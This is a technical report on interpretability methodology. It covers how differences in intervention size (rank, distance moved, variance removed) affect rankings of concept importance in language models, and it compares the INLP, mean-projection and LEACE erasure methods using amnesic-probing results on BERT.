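# Comparing the causal importance of concepts when interventions differ in size

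## What does it mean to rank concepts by causal importance, and what is the size of an intervention?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output, including which concepts the network relies on. To test a concept, such as part of speech or sentiment, they edit the network's internal state to remove or alter the concept, then measure how much the output changes. They rank concepts by causal importance by repeating this for several concepts and sorting the results.

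The edits are rarely the same size, and a larger edit may do more damage simply because it is larger. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six linguistic properties from a language model, removing 22 directions (roughly, independent pieces of the model's internal state) for one property and 738 for another.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers that it feeds to the next layer. Much of this work began with BERT, a 2018 Google model whose activations are each 768 numbers long. BERT fills in blanks, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". To prefer "is" over "are", it has to identify "author" as singular, even though the plural "teachers"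 is closer to the blank. To choose a verb at all, it has to identify which part of speech belongs there. Grammatical number and part of speech are the running examples in this report.

An activation $h$ is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $b$ of length one in that space, and the dot product $h \cdot b$ gives the activation's coordinate along it. If activations from sentences with singular subjects have high coordinates along $b$ and those from sentences with plural subjects have low ones, the direction encodes grammatical number. Several independent directions span a subspace.

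Researchers usually find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should label the words in "The cat meows for dinner" as determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so for a concept with two values, its weights are a direction. It can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

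### Why a readable concept need not be a used one

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "rich catalogue" of information present in activations. A probe is trained to find a concept anywhere in an activation, but the model's later layers may not use the information it finds. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates spurious encodings, which a probe can read but the model does not use, from functional ones, which feed the model's predictions. It also found that BERT has separate functional encodings of number for nouns and for verbs. At the position of the subject noun, erasing the noun encoding harmed subject-verb agreement, but erasing the verb encoding did not. A claim about the importance of number is therefore ambiguous unless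 it specifies the encoding and the position.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between how well a concept can be read from a model's activations and how much the model uses it. The study took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, few of them active at once. It ranked the features by alignment with the probe and again by how strongly the model's true/false answer responds to them. The two top-16 lists had two features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. Some of the first group's lead is expected, since its features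 were selected partly for their effect on the answer. The 6% result is more informative because it shows that features central to the probe can matter rather little to the answer.

A concept can also be causally important where probes recover little information about it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at object positions flipped the predicted count, even though probes recovered little count information there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but replacing the activations had no effect. Ranking concepts by probe accuracy therefore cannot replace ranking them by intervention.

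### Erasing, steering and swapping

An intervention can answer at least three causal questions, and they need different edits.

To test whether a model needs a concept, researchers erase it by editing activations until a stated class of probes can no longer read it, then see what stops working. Erasure is stricter than ablation, which removes or replaces a chosen part of the activation. In a two-number example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, so deleting one copy is an ablation but erases nothing.

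To test whether a concept can change the output, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the concept's direction $b$ to the activation $h$, which gives $h' = h + \alpha b$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it.

Researchers use a swap to test what the model would do if the concept had another value. They take the coordinate along $b$ from a donor sentence, such as a plural one, and write it into the activation of a singular one, leaving everything else unchanged.

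Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, get erasure and a version of the swap out of one formula. Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be perpendicular directions that carry number in BERT, and let $\lambda_j = h \cdot b_j$ be the coordinates along them. The edit is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j ,$$

which multiplies each of these coordinates by $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ they become zero, number is gone, and BERT's choice between "is" and "are" should fall to about 50% correct. With $\alpha = 2$ they change sign, singular becomes plural, and accuracy should fall toward 0%. When Hao and Linzen edited every position at layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. That is strong evidence that the model uses these directions. The headline figure comes from $\alpha = 5$ and eight directions,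 however, and $\alpha = 5$ sends each coordinate to minus four times its starting value. This is a swap with a good deal of steering mixed in. Smaller settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

The three questions can have different answers for the same concept. Suppose two features each suffice to produce a behavior. Removing one changes nothing, because the other remains, yet adding either one produces the behavior. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to ablation for this reason. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an added direction may bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature. An edit that changes the output shows a way to control it, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such an edit does not show that the model would have behaved differently without the edited part.

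Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran all three kinds of edit on one concept, whether an answer is factually correct, and warn that the edits are "not interchangeable". Steering Qwen2-7B from one end of the range of strengths they tested to the other lowered its error rate from 61% to 52%, while steering along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. Swapping, tested on five models, located the effect in at most five dimensions. Erasure reduced the detection of correct answers to chance, which they interpret as showing that the erased directions are necessary. But the failure was in the detector, not in the model's own answering, so the result shows that the detector depends on those directions and leaves open whether the model does.

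### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is accuracy drop, which is the share of blanks the model fills correctly before the edit minus the share it fills correctly after. It misses any effect that doesn't change the model's answer.

Logit difference is a finer measure. A model gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the running example, we compare logit("is") − logit("are") before and after the edit. An edit that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it over the logit of a single word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also favors it over other measures when they disagree. For swaps, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports two variants: the fraction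 of the logit difference that the swap removes, and the share of swaps that flip the prediction.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If $p$ is the model's distribution over next words (or over words for the blank) before the edit and $q$ the one after,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)} .$$

It is zero when nothing has changed and is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is never negative, so an edit that improves the predictions can get the same score as one that makes them worse.

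The choice of measure can change a ranking even when the interventions stay the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a test of factual recall in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL that used a ratio to show how far the last token of the subject stands out. With the same model and edits, the ratio was 1.74 when the measure was probability and 0.77 when it was logit difference.

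### Measuring the edit

The size of an intervention, its dose, has several meanings, and papers often report just one of them.

Rank is the number of independent directions that the edit removes or changes. For erasure, it works like a strength setting, and *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) treats it as one. However, published counts of removed directions are not always ranks. For blanked-out words, Elazar and colleagues list 820 removed directions for one property in a 768-dimensional space, so those directions cannot all be independent. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two quantities for related reasons.

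Distance moved is the length of the change in the activation, $\|h' - h\|$, sometimes divided by the length of the original activation, $\|h\|$. Dividing helps because activations differ in length across layers and models, so the same steering coefficient can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes. Erasure removes the activation's coordinate along a direction, and that coordinate can be large or tiny even when every direction has length one. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measured the edits applied with unit-length directions and found that they differed in size.

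Variance removed is the share of the activations' total spread, over many inputs, that lies along the removed directions. Two rank-one edits can differ in variance removed by a factor of ten or more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, depending on the representation, while an average random direction accounted for 0.049% to 0.259%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that a similar gap limits its own experiment, which uses squared length instead of variance. A random subspace of $k$ dimensions out of $d$ captures only about $k/d$ of the squared length, and the learned subspace captures far more, so comparing them at equal rank cannot show whether an effect is specific to the learned direction or would also arise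 from another direction the model measurably uses.

Disturbance of the output is how much the edit changes the model's predictions in general, measured for instance by KL divergence. KL divergence is also an effect measure, so using it for both on the same text would divide an effect by itself. Disturbance is better measured on text where the concept should not matter. Hao and Linzen did this with words that have no grammatical number. Editing them along the number subspace left BERT's perplexity, a score of how poorly it predicts words, unchanged. Editing them along a random subspace, also of eight dimensions, multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average, so a random edit can disturb the model more than a concept edit of equal rank.

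The number of classes is a property of the concept, not the edit, but it affects all the other measures of an intervention's size. Grammatical number in English has two classes. Part of speech has 12 in the coarse scheme that Elazar and colleagues used and 45 in the fine one. With more classes, there are generally more directions to remove and more distinctions for the model to lose.

A toy model with three-number activations shows how these senses differ. The first number is 3 for singular subjects and −3 for plural ones, equally often. The second is 4 or −4, equally often, and encodes a property irrelevant to the blank. The third is always 12. The model chooses only between "is" and "are", and its logit difference ("is" minus "are") equals the first number. For the activation (3, 4, 12), it gives "is" a probability of about 95%.

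| Edit of (3, 4, 12) | Rank | Distance moved | Variance removed | KL divergence of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first number to 0 | 1 | 3 | 36% | 0.50 nats |
| Set the second number to 0 | 1 | 4 | 64% | 0 |
| Set the third number to 0 | 1 | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| Set the first two numbers to 0 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 0.50 nats |
| Add 5 to the third number | 1 | 5 | 0% | 0 |

The first three edits have equal rank, but the one that moves the activation farthest removes no variance, because the value it changes is the same for every sentence and so carries no information about the sentence. The last two edits move the activation the same distance but differ on every other measure. Erasing number alone disturbs the output exactly as much as erasing both number and the irrelevant property, but has half the rank. A researcher who compares edits "of the same size" therefore needs to say which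 measure of size they mean.

### An effect is always the effect of some dose

Let $E(c, s)$ be the effect of editing concept $c$ at size $s$. A ranking is supposed to compare concepts, but an experiment measures $E(\text{number}, s_1)$ and $E(\text{part of speech}, s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are usually unequal. Suppose that erasing number removes one direction and lowers accuracy by 10 points, while erasing part of speech removes 20 directions and lowers accuracy by 30 points. Part of speech ranks first by total effect, but number ranks first by effect per direction, at 10 points compared with 1.5.

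Removing the same number of directions for each concept does not obviously help. If the researcher removes only one of the 20 directions for part of speech, probes can still read the concept from the other 19, so the experiment no longer measures what happens when part of speech is gone. Removing all 20 completes the erasure but makes the interventions unequal again. Elazar and colleagues had this problem with the six properties they studied, and they declined to rank them by importance because the erasures had removed such different portions of the representation.

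## What decides how many directions must be removed to erase a concept?

The number of directions depends on the erasure method as well as the concept. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions for one property because they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the direction a probe finds, trains another probe and repeats. More recent methods erase properties of the same kind with a few dozen directions at most, and need only one for a concept with two values, such as grammatical number. All of these methods aim at linear erasure, meaning that no linear probe can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a guess that ignores them.

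### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP to remove gender from word vectors and text representations. For a concept with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Remove the component of every activation along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

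   The probe now gives every activation the same score.

3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its direction too. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so ten rounds remove ten independent directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors and trained 300 probes on BERT activations. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

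With more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class, so one round can remove as many directions as there are classes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the erasures by Elazar and colleagues on BERT. INLP removed 779 directions for syntactic dependency (41 classes), 765 for fine part of speech (45 classes) and 240 for coarse part of speech (12 classes). Each count is an exact multiple of the number of classes (41 × 19, 45 × 17 and 12 × 20). The original experiments set the number of rounds at 20, so the counts seem to reflect the number of classes and the number of rounds allowed. The count of 779 is again too large to be a rank. After INLP removed 240 directions for coarse part of speech, a probe still identified it slightly more often than a constant guess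 would (33.9% compared with 31.8%).

### Removing the difference between class means

INLP needs so many rounds because the best direction for reading a concept generally differs from the best one to remove. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus noise, and a second contains only that noise. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weight vector points partly along a coordinate that has no information about the concept. Removing that vector leaves some of the concept behind.

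Mean projection avoids this by finding the direction without a probe. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) take the mean activation of each class, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and remove the direction $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, which makes the two means coincide. On GloVe vectors, one such projection reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to 50.6%, close to chance. INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level.

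The extra rounds have effects of their own. Thirty-five rounds of INLP had raised GloVe's agreement with human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when probes could barely detect gender anymore. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447, so most of the improvement came from removing directions of any kind. Using the improvement to measure the importance of gender would have badly inflated the result.

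### Why k classes need at most k − 1 directions

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased exactly when its classes have equal means. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. If the probe's loss function is convex, as the usual ones are, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. The probe therefore can't do better than it would if every activation sat at its class mean. If the class means are all equal, that would give the same output for every class, so the probe can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, the paper proves that if no linear probe can beat a constant guess under cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the class means must be equal.

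Suppose a concept has $k$ classes with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, and let $\mu$ be the overall mean. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix makes the class means equal only if it sends every difference $\mu_j - \mu$ to zero. But these differences are not independent, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j (\mu_j - \mu) = 0 ,$$

so any one of them follows from the others. They span at most $k-1$ dimensions, and removing that span erases the concept. No linear edit of lower rank than the span can do so, since an edit that changes only $r$ independent directions can't send more than $r$ independent vectors to zero.

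Erasing grammatical number therefore requires removing one direction, while erasing part of speech requires removing at most 11 for the coarse version (12 classes) and at most 44 for the fine version (45 classes). Some concepts require fewer than the maximum. For example, if the means for "small", "medium" and "large" lie on a straight line, removing one direction is enough for all three classes.

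In a test with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE, the method Belrose and colleagues propose, lowered the rank of BERT's activations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360 and still left the tags partly readable. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count one direction per class for both mean projection and LEACE, which gives 41, 45 and 12 directions, but the ranks are at most 40, 44 and 11 by the identity above.

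### LEACE

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ the whitening transformation, which rescales them so that every direction has equal variance and no two coordinates correlate. Let $Q$ be the perpendicular projection onto the span of the whitened differences $W(\mu_j - \mu)$. Then

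$$h' = h - W^{-1} Q\, W (h - \mu) .$$

From right to left, the formula centers the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that lies in the concept's subspace, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original. (When some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)

For two classes, this simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\, \delta , \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} \delta ,$$

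where $w$ is the direction that a least-squares probe would find. This makes the three methods easy to compare. INLP with such a probe reads the concept along $w$ and subtracts along $w$. Mean projection reads along $\delta$ and subtracts along $\delta$. LEACE reads along $w$, where the signal is cleanest, and subtracts along $\delta$, where the classes actually differ.

The guarantee covers every linear predictor and every convex loss. The edit is also the smallest possible under any distance that comes from an inner product, not just Euclidean distance. The result assumes that the researcher knows the true means and covariances.

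### Minimax erasure

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up erasure as a game. One player removes a fixed number of directions, the other trains the best linear probe on what is left, and the first player tries to maximize that probe's loss. For least-squares regression, the exact solution is to remove the direction given by the covariance between activations and labels, $X^\top y$. INLP instead first removes the direction of the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, which is generally different. For classification, they find an approximate solution by gradient descent and call the method R-LACE.

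The R-LACE paper shares three authors with the INLP paper, but its results contradicted their earlier conclusion about gender. On BERT representations of short biographies, a linear probe identified gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, which is below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP on the same representations reduced it only to 99.0%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, one per round, to match R-LACE, and by then accuracy at predicting the person's profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%.

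These low counts apply only to linear probes. A small neural network still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. Blocking nonlinear probes may take more directions, and the researcher partly chooses how many. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection intended to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, not just the means. The researcher sets the projection's rank, and they report that no value is best in general, because removing more of the concept also removes more of everything else.

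### How a change of coordinates changes the count

INLP can remove more directions than necessary, and Jin and colleagues show that the number it removes need not reflect anything about the concept. They construct a case in which INLP removes one direction or two for the same concept, depending only on the coordinates used to describe the activations.

Let $S$ and $N$ be independent standard normal variables. The label is the sign of $S$, and $N is noise. The activation has two coordinates, $(S + aN,\ N)$, for some fixed number $a$. For any $a$, subtracting $a$ times the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$, so no information is lost. A network's next layer could include this subtraction in its ordinary arithmetic, and the network would produce the same outputs for every value of $a$.

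With $a = 0$, the activation is $(S, N)$. A least-squares probe finds the direction $(1, 0)$. Removing it leaves only $N$, so INLP stops after one round.

With $a = 1$, the activation is $(S + N,\ N)$. The best probe computes the first coordinate minus the second, which is exactly $S$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Removing this leaves the perpendicular direction $(1, 1)$, and the activation's value along it is proportional to

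$$(S + N) + N = S + 2N .$$

The variance of $S + 2N$ is $1 + 4 = 5$, so its correlation with $S$ is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. A second probe can predict the label from it with about 65% accuracy, so INLP removes a second direction. The activation had only two directions, so none remain.

The other methods need to remove only one direction at $a = 1$. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero. An ideal R-LACE solution would do the same, because removing any other single direction by orthogonal projection would leave the means different. LEACE subtracts exactly $S$ from the first coordinate.

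| Edit of $(S+N,\ N)$ | Directions removed | What is left | Mean squared distance moved | Label readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | $\left(\tfrac{S+2N}{2},\ \tfrac{S+2N}{2}\right)$ | 0.5 | Yes, about 65% accuracy |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | $(0,\ 0)$ | 3 | No |
| Mean projection | 1 | $(0,\ N)$ | 2 | No |
| LEACE | 1 | $(N,\ N)$ | 1 | No |

INLP's first round moves the activation least because it leaves part of the concept in place. Its second round also deletes the noise $N$. If the model uses $N$ for something else, the measured effect of "erasing $S$" will include the damage from deleting $N$.

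If INLP continues until no signal is left, it removes two directions instead of one for every nonzero $a$. But the signal left after the first round shrinks smoothly as $a$ approaches zero, so with a practical stopping threshold INLP can still stop after one round when $a$ is small. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for probes with several outputs. When the target has two continuous components, INLP removes two directions at $a = 0$ and four at any other value, although a well-chosen rank-two edit is always enough.

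### Five quantities called dimension

The question "How many dimensions does this concept have?" can mean at least five things, which Jin and colleagues distinguish. Four of these meanings give the same answer in the example above.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value at $a=0$ | Value at $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Smallest number of weighted sums of the activation that retain all its information about the label | 1 | 1 |
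| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent directions in which the class means differ | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum guarding rank | Lowest rank of a linear edit that meets a stated standard of erasure | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Number of rounds before INLP stops | 1 | 2 |

The minimum guarding rank comes closest to answering this section's question, but it is undefined until a standard for erasure is specified. If the standard is that all linear probes fail, it equals the cross-covariance rank, the source of the $k-1$ bound. A stricter standard can give a different number. For example, suppose the label records whether a coordinate is far from zero in either direction. Both classes then have a mean of zero, so linear probes fail without any edit and the minimum guarding rank is zero. A nonlinear probe still predicts the label perfectly, and preventing this takes a rank-one edit.

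### What happens with real data

The dispute matters in practice because researchers do read INLP-style counts as dimensions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) train a series of linear probes for properties such as the speed and direction of motion, removing each probe's directions before training the next. They treat the number of probes before performance approaches chance as the property's dimensionality. Direction probes predict two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, so $K$ successful probes count as $2K$ dimensions. The count also depends on the cutoff for "chance", which the paper gives for direction as an $R^2$ (the share of variance the probe explains) of 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another.

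Jin and colleagues ran this procedure on artificial activations with four coordinates, where removing two directions was always enough to erase the angle. With 4,000 examples and $a = 0$, all 20 runs correctly stopped after one round. At $a = 0.25$, every run also stopped after one round, because the leftover signal was below the cutoff. At each value of $a$ they tested from 0.5 to 2, all 20 runs continued to at least a second round. The average at $a = 1$ was 5.75 rounds, even with a cap of eight. Under the $2K$ rule, that average would correspond to 11.5 dimensions in a representation that has only four.

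The difference was less clear with smaller samples. With 1,000 examples, 15 of 20 runs at $a = 1$ reached a second round. With 500 examples, nine of 20 runs at $a = 0$ also reached a second round, although one should have been enough.

Too little data can also make a one-direction concept seem to occupy several directions under mean projection. In another simulation, Jin and colleagues placed a two-class concept in one of 1,024 coordinates and estimated its direction from a sample. They scored new probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). After mean projection based on 100 examples, a new probe still scored 0.881. The score fell to 0.572 with 8,000 examples, and to 0.499 when they removed the true direction. A new probe may therefore succeed after one removal only because the researcher estimated the direction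 poorly.

Jin and colleagues also tested coordinate changes on a trained model, using Meta's video model V-JEPA2 and the concept of whether a hand is touching an object. After ten removals in the original coordinates, a probe's AUROC was 0.599. They then repeated the test after stretching the activations by up to ten times more in some directions than in others and standardizing each coordinate as usual. This time the AUROC after ten removals was 0.791, although the images and labels were the same and the stretching was reversible. In a separate check, they trained and tuned new probes for each version, and the concept was still more readable in the stretched version in all 25 comparisons. The experiment shows that the effect isn't confined to toy examples, though it covers only one concept in one model and Jin and colleagues call it exploratory.

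### Which procedures escape

INLP removes a direction by projecting onto the space perpendicular to it. Stretching or shearing the coordinates changes which directions are perpendicular, but rotating them doesn't. In the V-JEPA2 experiment, 20 random rotations changed the results only by rounding error.

Jin and colleagues prove that any invertible change of coordinates preserves the entire sequence of removals, including the count, if the definition of "perpendicular" changes with the coordinates. Two probe directions $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular when $u^\top G v = 0$, where $G$ is a fixed positive definite matrix. If the new activations are $z = A^\top h$, the new matrix must be $A^\top G A$. The probe must also find the equivalent direction in the new coordinates, so any penalty on large weights and any rule for breaking ties must change in the same way.

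One natural choice is $G = \Sigma$, the exact covariance matrix. Two directions are then perpendicular when the values read along them are uncorrelated. In the example with $a = 1$, the first probe reads $S$, and removing its direction under this definition turns $(S+N,\ N)$ into $(N,\ N)$. INLP then stops after one round with the same result as LEACE. In V-JEPA2, this version gave an AUROC of 0.518 after ten removals, and stretching the coordinates did not change it.

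Some common adjustments break the guarantee, such as shrinking the estimated covariance toward the identity matrix, which researchers do when they have few examples, and setting a floor under small variances. The theorem also doesn't single out covariance as the correct choice. Any matrix $G$ that changes consistently satisfies the theorem's condition, and two such matrices can give different counts.

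The number of directions that mean projection and LEACE remove doesn't depend on the coordinates, because an invertible linear map preserves linear independence among the mean differences. Mean projection's edit can still depend on the coordinates, while LEACE's doesn't. In the example, mean projection leaves $(0,\ N)$, which converts back to $(-N,\ N)$ in the original coordinates, so the place that held $S$ now holds noise. LEACE's result converts back to $(0,\ N)$, which is what it would have produced in the original coordinates.

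### What a direction count can and cannot support

Mean projection and LEACE remove as many directions as there are independent differences between the class means. When a concept has far fewer classes than the model has dimensions, this number is usually at its limit, the number of classes minus one, so a researcher can often guess it without examining the model. Relabeling the same text with 45 part-of-speech tags instead of 12 raises the limit from 11 to 44 without changing the model.

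An INLP count describes an edit made with a particular probe, dataset and stopping rule. It's worth reporting, ideally alongside the edit's actual rank, because a random control has to remove the same number of directions. It isn't evidence that a concept is spread across hundreds of directions in the model. Neither kind of count measures how much of the activations' variance the concept accounts for or how much the model relies on it.

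This is a problem for the obvious correction, which is to divide each concept's effect by the number of directions removed. Suppose that erasing concept A lowers accuracy by 10 points, erasing concept B lowers it by 8, and INLP removes one direction for each. A ranks first, with 10 points per direction. If we then rewrite the activations so that INLP needs two rounds for A, as in the example with $a = 1$, and have the next layer undo the change, the model's outputs stay the same when nothing is erased. But A's score falls to 5 even if its total effect stays at 10, so B now ranks first. In practice A's total effect may well change too, because the second round can delete information unrelated to A.

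LEACE fixes the coordinate problem, but the divisor is usually $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of classes. If erasing part of speech lowers performance by 30 points under either tagging scheme, the score is 2.7 points per direction with 12 tags and 0.7 with 45.

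## How far does the ranking depend on the correction for size?

Dividing by the number of directions is only one way to correct for size. Elazar and colleagues published enough figures to try several others on the same data. Any one of four properties can rank first, depending on which correction a researcher chooses.

### The amnesic probing experiment

Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, erases a property and then measures how accurately BERT still predicts words. In their first experiment, they edited the last layer, just before the prediction. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%. In a second version, they replaced the word with a blank, and accuracy started at about 57%.

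The six properties were dependency label (a word's grammatical role, such as subject), fine part of speech, coarse part of speech, named-entity type (such as person or organization), whether a phrase starts at the word, and whether one ends there. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They used this control as a yes-or-no test, concluding that BERT uses a property if erasing it did more damage than removing random directions.

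When the word was visible, erasing phrase starts (36 directions) or phrase ends (22 directions) slightly raised accuracy, so there is no damage to correct for size. The other four erasures lowered accuracy.

| | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 738 | 585 | 264 | 133 |
| Accuracy before | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.00% |
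| Accuracy after random removal | 12.31% | 56.47% | 89.65% | 92.56% |
| Accuracy after erasure | 7.05% | 12.31% | 61.92% | 83.14% |

### Six scores, four winners

The scores below are calculated from that published table; Elazar and colleagues did not report them. "Excess" is the drop from erasure minus the drop from random removal, and bold marks the highest score in each row.

| Score | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech | Named entities |
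|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drop (points) | **87.1** | 81.8 | 32.2 | 10.9 |
| Excess (points) | 5.3 | **44.2** | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| Raw drop per direction | 0.118 | **0.140** | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Excess as a share of the accuracy random removal left | 43% | **78%** | 31% | 10% |
| Excess per direction | 0.007 | 0.075 | **0.105** | 0.071 |
| Raw drop divided by random drop | 1.06 | 2.2 | 7.2 | **7.5** |

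Dependency goes from first to last when we subtract the random drop. Dividing the raw drop by the random drop reverses the original order completely. Fine part of speech does best overall, ranking first three times, but it ranks below coarse part of speech when we subtract the random drop and then divide by the number of directions.

The results differ again in the version with blanks. Coarse part of speech has a larger excess than fine part of speech (21.3 points compared with 18.7), although its raw drop is less than half as large.

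### Why dependency had to come last

Removing 738 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves 30 dimensions. This alone lowered BERT's accuracy to 12.31%, the same as when fine part of speech was removed. Accuracy was already so close to its floor that erasing dependency could hardly lower it further.

Accuracy stays above zero even when an edit deletes everything in the activation, because BERT then predicts the same word every time and that word is sometimes correct. In their rerun, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 random directions, more than the activation space has dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.67%.

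With that floor, dependency's excess could be at most 12.31 − 4.67 = 7.6 points, less than the 9.4 points for named entities. Dependency would therefore rank last under subtraction however much BERT relies on it, unless the edited model did even worse than one that ignores its input. The floor also limits dependency's raw drop per direction. The drop could be at most 89.5 points, which over 738 directions is 0.121 points per direction, just below the 0.122 for coarse part of speech.

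In the version with blanks, erasing dependency and removing random directions both left BERT at 4.67% accuracy, with the same KL divergence from the original predictions (7.77). The excess is zero, but because both interventions pushed accuracy to its floor, this result can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

A finer measure can sometimes detect damage when accuracy is already at its floor. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic problems, which the model never answered correctly. Accuracy couldn't fall any further, so the study used log-probabilities to choose and test parts of the model. For BERT, the available alternative is KL divergence, which doesn't fix the comparison because it can't recover information that random removal has already deleted. With the word visible, KL divergence was 8.11 after random removal and 8.53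 after erasing dependency, an excess of 0.4. The excess was 3.0 for fine part of speech, 2.9 for coarse part of speech and 1.2 for named entities, the same order as for accuracy.

### A rerun with larger controls and smaller erasures

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE on dependency and both versions of part of speech. These are the drops with the word visible, in percentage points:

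| Method | Score | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Raw drop | 85.4 | 79.5 | 21.2 |
| INLP | Excess | −4.1 | −9.7 | 17.3 |
| Mean projection | Raw drop | 14.6 | 28.7 | 7.3 |
| Mean projection | Excess | 14.5 | 28.5 | 7.2 |
| LEACE | Raw drop | 7.3 | 23.2 | 3.9 |
| LEACE | Excess | 6.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |

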